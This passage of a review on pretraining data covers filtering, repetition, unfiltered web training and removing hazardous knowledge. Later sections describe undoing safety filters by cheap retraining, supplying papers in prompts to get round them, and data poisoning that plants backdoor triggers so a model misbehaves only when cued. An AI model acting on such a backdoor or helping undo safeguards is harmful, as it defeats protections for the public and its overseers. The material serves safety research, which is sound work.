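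The best public comparison of datasets at somewhat larger scale is still the one Li and colleagues made for DCLM. Gundlach and colleagues read it as showing that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs, although Li and colleagues claim a tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline. The choice among ordinary web corpora seems to have had a moderate effect, and the best filtering a larger one.

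### What the small experiments leave out

Patel and Han's models were tiny. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. A budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs therefore allows for a model of about 290 million parameters trained on about 6 billion tokens. By the same six-FLOP estimate, the larger of Ai2's Olmo 3 models took about 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, 100,000 times as many.

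The result could move either way at that scale. Large models may need less filtering, which would reduce the advantage of the newer corpora. However, OpenWebText has only 9 billion tokens. That is enough for a small run, but a large one would have to repeat them hundreds of times, so the size of the newer corpora would matter much more than it did in the experiment.

Model design probably gets too little credit, as Patel and Han themselves argue. Much of the work on architecture and training methods since 2019 went into making large runs possible, by keeping them from becoming numerically unstable or running out of processor memory. An improvement that lets a developer use 10²⁵ FLOPs without the run collapsing may show no gain at 10¹⁹.

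The choice of tests favours curated data. OLMES includes MMLU and the ARC science questions, on which FineWeb-Edu showed its largest gains over ordinary web text. Curators have spent years choosing filters by their effect on tests of this kind, so a corpus selected that way should have a large multiplier on them. Its multiplier for fixing a program or writing a decent letter could be much smaller. Li and colleagues' check for leaked questions does not rule this out, because text can resemble an exam without containing any of its questions.

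Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, the training stage that uses rewards. Both matter a great deal in current models. Ho considers synthetic data the strongest part of the case for data, so on his view a factor of 12 could well be too low for a model trained in 2026. Patel and Han worry that if synthetic text adds little, progress in pretraining could stall, because the supply of internet text to filter is limited.

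Whether a gain counts as coming from data or from algorithms is partly a matter of classification. A developer who invents a way to generate maths problems and trains a model on them has improved both the algorithm and the data, and no experiment can determine which one caused the gain. The same is true of a collection of problems for reinforcement learning, which is useless without a training method that can learn from rewards.

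### Evidence from the largest models

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released by OpenAI in November 2026, provides unusually good evidence about the company's largest models. It reports internal measurements of pretraining loss, published in the hope that developers would adopt a shared measure of progress. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each token, so a lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

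OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

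These figures do not separate the effect of data from other causes. From one model to the next, OpenAI could change the corpus, the architecture, the number of parameters and the compute at once, and the chart shows only the combined result. It plots loss against dates, but Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same figures plotted against training FLOPs. Without compute figures, nobody can calculate a multiplier. Even with them, measuring how much of the gain came from data would require training the same recipe on an old corpus and a new one, as Patel and Han did.

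Measuring loss on a sample of code makes the problem worse, because a model with more code in its training mix will usually get better at predicting code, including OpenAI's own, without necessarily getting better at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code as an example of the dull work that may bring further gains. Such an improvement would be a real effect of curation, but a loss measured on code would exaggerate its general value.

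The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing capacity that had become available in the meantime. Better data may well have been part of that research, but public information does not show how much it contributed.

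Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the held-out sample is small and relays a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new one produces longer tokens, each is harder to guess, so the loss per token can rise even though the model is no worse. That would affect comparisons with GPT-4 more than it would affect the steep fall in 2026.

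Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes current models useful. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models improved enormously. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

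In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base versions had equal loss. Their capability rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress would not show up in pretraining loss. Patel and Han's comparison of data with model design would also miss that half, because it covers only pretraining.

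## When filtering stops helping

A strict filter raises the average quality of a training set but leaves fewer tokens in it. Small models need far fewer tokens than remain, but a large model may run out of good text before it finishes training. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline, the strictly filtered set described earlier, has 3.8 trillion, so even four epochs (full passes) over it give only about 15 trillion. Many developers also train far past the Chinchilla ratio, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. At 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek V4, the trillion-parameter model would need 600 trillion tokens, two and a half times DCLM's whole unfiltered pool.

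A developer who runs short of good text can repeat it or filter less strictly and let in worse text. Which works better depends on how quickly text loses its value when a model trains on it repeatedly.

### What a repeated token is worth

Many developers treat four epochs as the practical limit. The figure comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who found that training on the same text for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on fresh text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the loss of value more directly, by training models of 23 to 361 million parameters on repeated text and calculating how much fresh text would have given the same result. A token in its second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. At up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four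 or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs.

The trillion-parameter model would need 5.3 epochs of DCLM-Baseline to reach 20 trillion tokens. If each of the 16.2 trillion repeated tokens counted for half as much as a fresh one, the run would equal about 12 trillion fresh tokens. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from very small models to a very large one.

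Larger models generally tolerate less repetition of the same text. When Chai and Xiong kept the corpus fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that each extra epoch does more damage than the one before. Much stronger weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorising, reduced the damage by about 70 percent. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported a further gain from also training on copies of the text with random words masked out, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that the number of useful epochs rises with the amount of text, so limits measured on small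 samples may be too pessimistic for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### Training on the unfiltered web

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) found that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks, and suggested that the filter was optimising a poor stand-in for quality. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that the right strictness depends on compute. The experiments trained models to match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs and a popular filter that kept about a tenth of them. When training covered 128 million examples, the filtered set gave 7.5 points more accuracy than the full pool. The full pool gave higher accuracy beyond 450 million examples, by which point a model trained on the filtered set had seen every pair about 35 times.

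Mohri and colleagues took this to its extreme and asked whether language models need a filter at all. They judge a dataset by its best achievable loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \ell(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N))$$

Here D is the dataset, M the number of parameters, N the number of training steps, 𝒜 the training procedure and ℓ the loss on test text. The dataset's score is the lowest test loss a model can reach by training on it, with no limit on model size or training steps. In practice, the team varied both over several orders of magnitude until the results levelled off or it ran out of compute.

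Nobody could do this for all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's pool. They filtered the smallest sample in five ways: with the English, repetition and common-word rules one at a time, with all the hand-written rules together (the RefinedWeb version), and with the whole DCLM pipeline. They then trained models on each version, often for many epochs, and measured the models' loss on three cleaner collections: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts.

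A 15-million-parameter model did better when trained on filtered text. Even after 100 billion training tokens, about 150 epochs, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of catching up with four of the five filtered versions. In models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample overtook all five after enough steps, and sooner in larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample, even though 72 percent of that sample had failed the English filter and the test text was clean English.

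The DCLM pipeline left only about 14 million of the 670 million tokens, which may be far too few for a model with a billion parameters. The team therefore gave the DCLM version 100 million tokens, but it still performed worse. Results on three sets of easy questions were noisier but roughly similar.

### Why junk does so little harm

In one experiment, Mohri and colleagues also added new web documents with the words in random order, up to eight times as much text as the original sample. The smallest model did worse with every amount of scrambled text. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled documents than without them at every amount except the largest. Scrambled text still contains information because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", appear near each other.

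The other experiment added documents made of 10,000 invented words, each a string of three to eight random letters. These documents contain nothing to learn about language. They did some harm, but the harm shrank as the models grew.

The team's explanation is that a large enough model can separate good text from bad. It learns to recognise a scrambled page from its first few words and handles it with parts of the network that do not interfere with the rest. A small model has no room for this, so junk takes up space that it needs for ordinary sentences. This account fits well with the finding that the model trained on scrambled text lost its advantage at the first word of a document, where there is not yet any text to show whether the page will be scrambled.

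They also prove a version of the idea for a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks. If the model has room for r patterns, its extra error is

$$\sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2$$

where σ_j is the strength of the jth strongest pattern. With enough room the sum is zero, and the junk tasks cost nothing. But the proof assumes that the inputs of different tasks are perfectly distinguishable, so it cannot show that a language model really can tell good pages from bad ones. The experiments have to carry that part of the argument.

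### False text that looks reliable

The explanation fails for text that is wrong but looks exactly like good text. If enough pages state in ordinary prose that the capital of France is Copenhagen, a model of any size will learn the wrong capital, because nothing distinguishes those pages from accurate ones.

Mohri and colleagues model this by assuming that a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant text. Suppose a share p of that text is right, and a filter keeps a share t of the true statements and f of the false ones. After filtering, the probability of the right answer is

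$$p' = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

If half the statements in a text collection are true and the filter keeps 80 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones, the probability that a statement is true rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If 95 percent were already true, the same filter raises it only from 0.95 to 0.97. If the filter instead favours well-written falsehoods, keeping 40 percent of the true statements and 80 percent of the false ones, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90. This could happen because the classifiers described earlier respond to a page's style as well as its content.

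To see how common such text is, the team searched Common Crawl for documents on questions from four MMLU subjects and had a language model judge them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, the figures were 5.89 and zero. The team calls this a very brief study, and the web is likely to be most reliable on exam questions with settled answers. The check does not cover disputed subjects or text that somebody planted to mislead a model.

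### How far away the crossing is

With larger samples, models needed much more training before the unfiltered text gave better results than the RefinedWeb version. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch on the 670-million-token sample to beat the best RefinedWeb result, roughly three on a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten on one of 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model never did so on the largest sample.

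Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens. The crossing came out near 10³⁰ FLOPs whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs. That is about 2,000 times their figure for frontier pretraining, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, which they take from a 2025 model. It is also ten times the largest run in a forecast they cite for 2030.

The two estimates agree on total compute but imply very different training runs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, the first implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained for some 40 epochs on the pool, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters and four epochs. The crossing for the billion-parameter model on the largest sample took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the projection extends more than nine orders of magnitude beyond it. The projection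 also compares the pool only with RefinedWeb's rules, not with the stricter DCLM filter. The pool dates from before 2023 and contains little AI-written text, and the team does not know whether the larger amount on today's web would change the result.

### Results in favour of strict filters

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. With the total number of training tokens held equal, ten epochs of the strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch of the RefinedWeb version from which it is selected, which is ten times larger. This held across a wide range of compute budgets.

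The result depended on adjusting the weight decay. In Fang and colleagues' largest runs, with 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion training tokens, a model trained for one epoch on DCLM-Baseline averaged 0.550 across 22 tests. Training for ten epochs on a tenth as much text scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with it doubled. Repetition still lowered the score, but by less than switching to the more loosely filtered RefinedWeb would have. They add that the order would probably reverse if data were much scarcer than compute, with a couple of epochs of RefinedWeb beating many epochs of DCLM-Baseline.

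Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, found the same for German, where much less text is available. They kept the 5 percent of 496 million web documents that were coherent, informative and educational, about 28 billion tokens. With a budget of 100 billion training tokens, a model of 350 million parameters made 3.6 passes through this subset and averaged 39.2 percent on six tests. A model that made one pass through a random sample of the same collection averaged 34.4 percent. The lead was slightly larger for models of one billion parameters. At 350 million parameters, the model trained on the subset still led when the budget doubled and it made 7.2 passes.

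Strict filtering alone was not enough. A model trained for 4.8 epochs on a different German set, 21 billion tokens selected by other researchers' filters, scored 33.1 percent, below the model trained on the random sample. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute the low score to the weaker models that had rated the set's pages.

### Different filters at different scales

A study at Meta shows why results from one scale may not hold at another. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of Common Crawl text by filtering, deduplicating and rewriting it. They trained more than 2,000 models on them, with up to 8 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and fitted the usual scaling law to each version:

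$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

In this formula, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss from having too small a model, the second is the loss from having too little text, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Changing the text altered the exponents α and β as well as the coefficients A and B. A lower coefficient shrinks its term by the same factor at every scale, but a change in an exponent can make one dataset better for small runs and another better for large ones.

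Two of the study's fitted curves show this. For a very large model, where the model-size term drops out, training on D tokens of data filtered only by perplexity (how well a small model predicts the text) gives a loss of about 1537/D^0.23 + 0.35. Also removing offensive pages, garbled text and pages with few links gives about 210/D^0.16 + 0.36. The heavier filtering gives a lower loss at 100 billion tokens (4.0 against 4.9) but a higher one at 10 trillion (2.1 against 1.9). The curves cross at roughly 2 trillion tokens, ten times more than any model in the study trained on.

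Their deduplication results suggest the opposite. Removing exact duplicates left 83 percent of the text and cut the compute needed by a factor of 100, and removing near-duplicates as well raised the factor to about 300. If that is right, deduplication helps far more at large scale than the amount of text it removes would suggest. But the factors are hard to believe. The fitted curve for the version without exact duplicates levels off at a loss of 0.05, which would mean the model gives the correct next word a probability of around 95 percent on average. Ordinary language is far less predictable than that. Their method also kept the copy with the lowest perplexity from each group of duplicates, so it did some quality filtering too.

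Training on a mixture of original pages and pages rewritten by a language model consistently beat training on either kind alone. The best proportion changed with scale.

### Which conditions decide the result

Most of the disagreement comes from how far each experiment exhausted the filtered text. Chai and Xiong found that the cost of repetition follows one number, the extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter:

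$$z = \frac{(R-1)\,N}{U}$$

R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. The table applies this to the experiments above. For the experiment by Mohri and colleagues, the table gives the number of epochs a model would have made over the RefinedWeb version in the training time the unfiltered text needed to outperform it.

| Experiment | Parameters | Unique filtered tokens | Epochs | z | Better text |
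|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aynetdinov and colleagues, longer run | 350 million | 28 billion | 7.2 | 0.08 | Filtered |
| Fang and colleagues, largest run | 12.6 billion | 25 billion | 10 | 4.5 | Filtered |
| Mohri and colleagues, largest sample | 1 billion | 1.3 billion | 77 | 58 | Unfiltered |
| Mohri and colleagues, smallest sample | 1 billion | 87 million | 7.7 | 77 | Unfiltered |

Strict filtering worked best where z was low, and unfiltered data worked best where z was more than ten times higher. The experiments also used different baselines. Fang and colleagues and Aynetdinov and colleagues compared repeated text with one pass over a larger set, which was too little training to use the larger set fully. Those larger sets had also already been partly filtered. Mohri and colleagues trained on every dataset for as long as the results kept improving, and their baseline was the raw web.

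The trillion-parameter model has a z of about 1.1 at 20 tokens per parameter, so DCLM-Baseline could well remain a good choice for it. At 600 tokens per parameter, z rises to about 41, and a looser filter would probably do better. That run would take about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, far below 10³⁰. Developers are therefore likely to benefit from loosening the strictest filters long before they would benefit from dropping filters altogether.

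Experiments with filters of medium strictness support this. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed high-scoring DCLM pages with ordinary ones. The best high-scoring set came from the top 5 percent of pages up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which a set from the top 10 percent did better. When they added other kinds of scarce text, such as German to English, they could repeat it 15 to 20 times because the rest of the mixture kept supplying fresh text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that training on all the unfiltered text worked better than repeated passes over strictly filtered text, and concluded that a filter of intermediate strictness was probably best. It also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated text than ordinary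 models, the only kind Mohri and colleagues tested.

Developers can also get more out of pages that a strict filter would reject. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) applied a second, finer filter to web pages ranked just below the top tier. Models trained on the result had 13.7 percent lower loss on coding tests than models trained on the top tier, although the top tier had not been through the second filter. *Introspective X Training* (2026) kept the weaker pages and labeled each one by quality, which worked better than discarding them, and the advantage grew with compute. If large models benefit from bad text because they can tell it apart from good text, labels should make that easier.

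### The reasons that remain

Cost will remain a good reason to filter for a long time. At present budgets, filtering lets developers reach the same loss with less compute, and small models may never do better on raw text than on filtered text. Many companies want small models because they are cheap to run, so developers would keep filtering even if the largest training runs no longer needed it.

Safety is a separate reason to filter, and compute affects this kind of filtering differently. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed text on a chosen subject and found that, as compute grew, filtered models improved more slowly on that subject than unfiltered ones, so the gap between them widened. A large model can learn to ignore noise such as scrambled pages, but it can't easily make up for information it never received.

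Developers may also filter text because of the opinions or attitudes it expresses. Today they can often defend this on grounds of quality, because strict filters raise test scores. With enough compute, that defence would weaken because the rejected pages would improve the model's predictions. A developer who still left them out would need to give another reason. A model trained on everything would learn from whatever mix of views people happen to publish online, so keeping everything would not be neutral either. Mohri and colleagues measured loss and simple question answering in models without post-training, so their results do not show how unfiltered text would affect the positions an assistant takes.

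## Removing dangerous knowledge and resisting planted text

Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, but the facts it learned in pretraining stay in its parameters. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. In most earlier tests, a few hundred steps or fewer of further training undid safeguards added after pretraining. A developer could instead leave the dangerous facts out of the pretraining text. That works only if a filter can find them and an attacker can't easily put them back.

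### Filtering out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on larger models than earlier open experiments had used. They tried to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless subjects, such as virology and methods of gene transfer.

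Their pipeline begins with a keyword list. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted terms from 24,453 documents on the target subjects, and the final list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass without further review, and 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents did. The rest can go to a classifier, which the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazard-related text from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than one percent of the compute used for training.

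The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list caught, 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of midtraining documents. A weaker version used the classifier in midtraining to keep harmless documents that the keyword list had caught, and removed 4.96 percent of documents at that stage. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM. For the filtered models, the team repeated a little of the text so that every model trained on the same amount.

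A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent and random guessing scores 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that scores each answer separately, so a model can't compare the options. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The team found no overall loss on tests of other subjects.

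The main result is that the filtered models resisted relearning the removed subject even when the team trained them on up to 305 million tokens of text about it, over 10,000 steps. They resisted more than ten times as long as models with only post-training safeguards. The contrast was even clearer with harmless text. Training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject.

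The team also tried to teach the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazard-related documents to include errors, then added the results to midtraining. This often raised scores on the benchmark instead of lowering them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the rewritten text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

These models were fairly weak. They had no post-training, and the team trained the unfiltered one only until it passed 50 percent on the original benchmark. Multiple-choice results are also weak evidence of whether a model could help someone through months of laboratory work.

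Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made this much harder, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. This is a large gap for an assistant that searches the web, though a person who can find the right paper may not need the model's help. A company that keeps its weights private could even use this gap to its advantage by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts.

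### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that retraining O'Brien and colleagues' model for ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 processor and costs $50. They conclude that anyone with suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100. However, that figure is the price of the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried, which the models withstood, so the true price is probably higher. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more.

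They expect the text to be the harder thing to get. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover other hazards besides biology, cost more than $200,000 to build, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. If so, a filter protects most where the removed knowledge is scattered or secret, and least where someone has already collected it.

Protein models are an example of the second kind. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, excluding those from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with a greater effect at larger sizes, but left them about as good on other proteins. However, viral sequences are available in public databases, and retraining on them restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost only $47 to $79 in processor time.

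A filter's apparent durability also depends on the test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data of a model with about one billion parameters. After retraining on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This need not contradict O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 300 million tokens, because predicting a paper is much easier than answering questions about its contents. A model can quickly improve at prediction by picking up the style and common vocabulary of medical papers, and the unfiltered model did not receive this extra training.

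Glarou and Jaggi propose using the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts medical text worse. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing the filter alone. In their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, it took only 3 times as many. The method did little harm to performance on general text, but performance on biology, the field closest to medicine, fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

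### Smaller cuts and missed documents

Deleting whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject. A news story about a drought may contain two sentences on infectious disease, and the filter must either delete the story or keep those sentences. Models can learn even from short fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from scattered phrases in its English training text.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested removing individual tokens instead, again with medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to keep. A classifier scored every token in its context, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. The training program then either ignored the medical tokens when adjusting the model or replaced them with a placeholder. Filtering tokens removed more medical ability than deleting documents did, for the same loss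 of ability in biology. With the placeholder method, a 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30.

Classifiers make mistakes, however. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), more than half of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' hazard filter flags are harmless (44 percent precision), and the filter misses one hazardous document in 50 (98 percent recall). To test how much missed documents matter, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The filter lost much of its effect when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through.

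Their alternative reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Documents labelled as hazardous can change only that part, and the developer deletes it after training. Unlabelled documents on the same subject also tend to change mainly the reserved part, so a labelling mistake does less damage. Shilov and colleagues used this to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost performance took 92 million tokens, the same as for a strict filter and seven times as many as for a standard method of removing knowledge after training. However, the model needed about 6 percent more compute to reach the same level on other subjects.

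Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects at once. Their 800-million-parameter model had separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. With ordinary filtering, the company would have to train a separate model for each group of users. For five groups, the modular method took a fifth as much training. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues also found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subjects more in larger models, with little effect on other subjects. If a developer releases the weights, the modular method restricts access to a subject only if the developer deletes its module first.

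### What the largest developers say they remove

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33 percent, and the models kept their useful abilities. This reduction is useful but leaves most of the measured knowledge in place. For example, if random guessing scored 25 percent and the unfiltered model scored 55, the filtered model would score about 45.

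Experiments do not show how companies filter the training data for their own products. O'Brien and colleagues note that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned by 2025 that they filter harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result. Anthropic's 2026 documents, described earlier, are no more specific.

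Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker could learn a lot from a collection of everything a hazard filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered documents for this reason, even though the subject was only a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. They published their code, their models, the share of text removed and the test results. A commercial developer could report the share removed and the test results without revealing much.

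### Why some toxic text can help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that leaving abuse and slurs out of the training data can make a model more toxic after post-training. (The lead author is Kenneth Li of Harvard, not the Li of DataComp-LM.) They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, a fairly clean web collection, and added enough text from the forum 4chan to make up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic and scored its output from 0 to 100 with an automatic toxicity rater.

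| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10 percent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but each treatment made it less toxic than the clean model. Steering produced the largest differences. A model's state at each token is a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space those numbers describe. Steering changes the numbers as the model writes, pushing its state away from the toxic direction.

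The trouble is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, which they call entanglement, as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each v is the direction of one concept, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means that concept i shares nothing with any other, and a value of 1 means that its direction lies along the same line as another's. If toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for, say, informal speech, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units along the direction for informal speech. A developer would have to steer gently or accept damage to the model's ordinary writing.

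Li and colleagues propose that when a model sees more examples of a concept, the direction representing that concept in its internal states overlaps less with those of other concepts. They first tested this in a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its overlap with the others was high, and the overlap fell as they added examples. They did not measure overlap directly in the larger models, but they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the internal states slightly more accurately when the training text included 4chan.

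With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10 percent 4chan data and rose beyond that. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The best case for the method is therefore weak steering of the 4chan model, which gave lower toxicity than strong steering of the clean model and did much less damage. The models were small, trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, and the ones with more 4chan data also had more text in total. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share by experiment.

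O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this differs from the biology results because the two kinds of filtering remove different things. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily reconstruct it. Insulting people takes no special knowledge, and a model can assemble an insult from words in harmless text. Filtering abusive text therefore leaves a model largely able to insult people but removes examples that would help it recognise abuse. In support of this, O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones.

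A model may not need to know dangerous biology to recognise requests for it and refuse them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this by training models to refuse health questions. The model whose medical tokens had been replaced refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. This is probably because it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. It was poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily teach it to refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology. A model trained on data filtered by whole documents learned the refusals badly and also refused many ordinary requests.

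The distinction between knowledge and behaviour fits the evidence well, though nobody has yet tested it by removing both kinds of text from the same model's training data. If it holds, deleting text that expresses an unwanted attitude will be a less reliable safeguard than deleting text about a technical subject.

### How few planted documents are enough

In data poisoning, someone places text in a training set to change how the trained model behaves. The filters described so far deal mostly with text that nobody wrote for that purpose. The usual aim of poisoning is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

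Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks by the percentage of training text an attacker controls, which made large models look safe. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent of a 260-billion-token training set would have to plant 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether that percentage determines if an attack succeeds.

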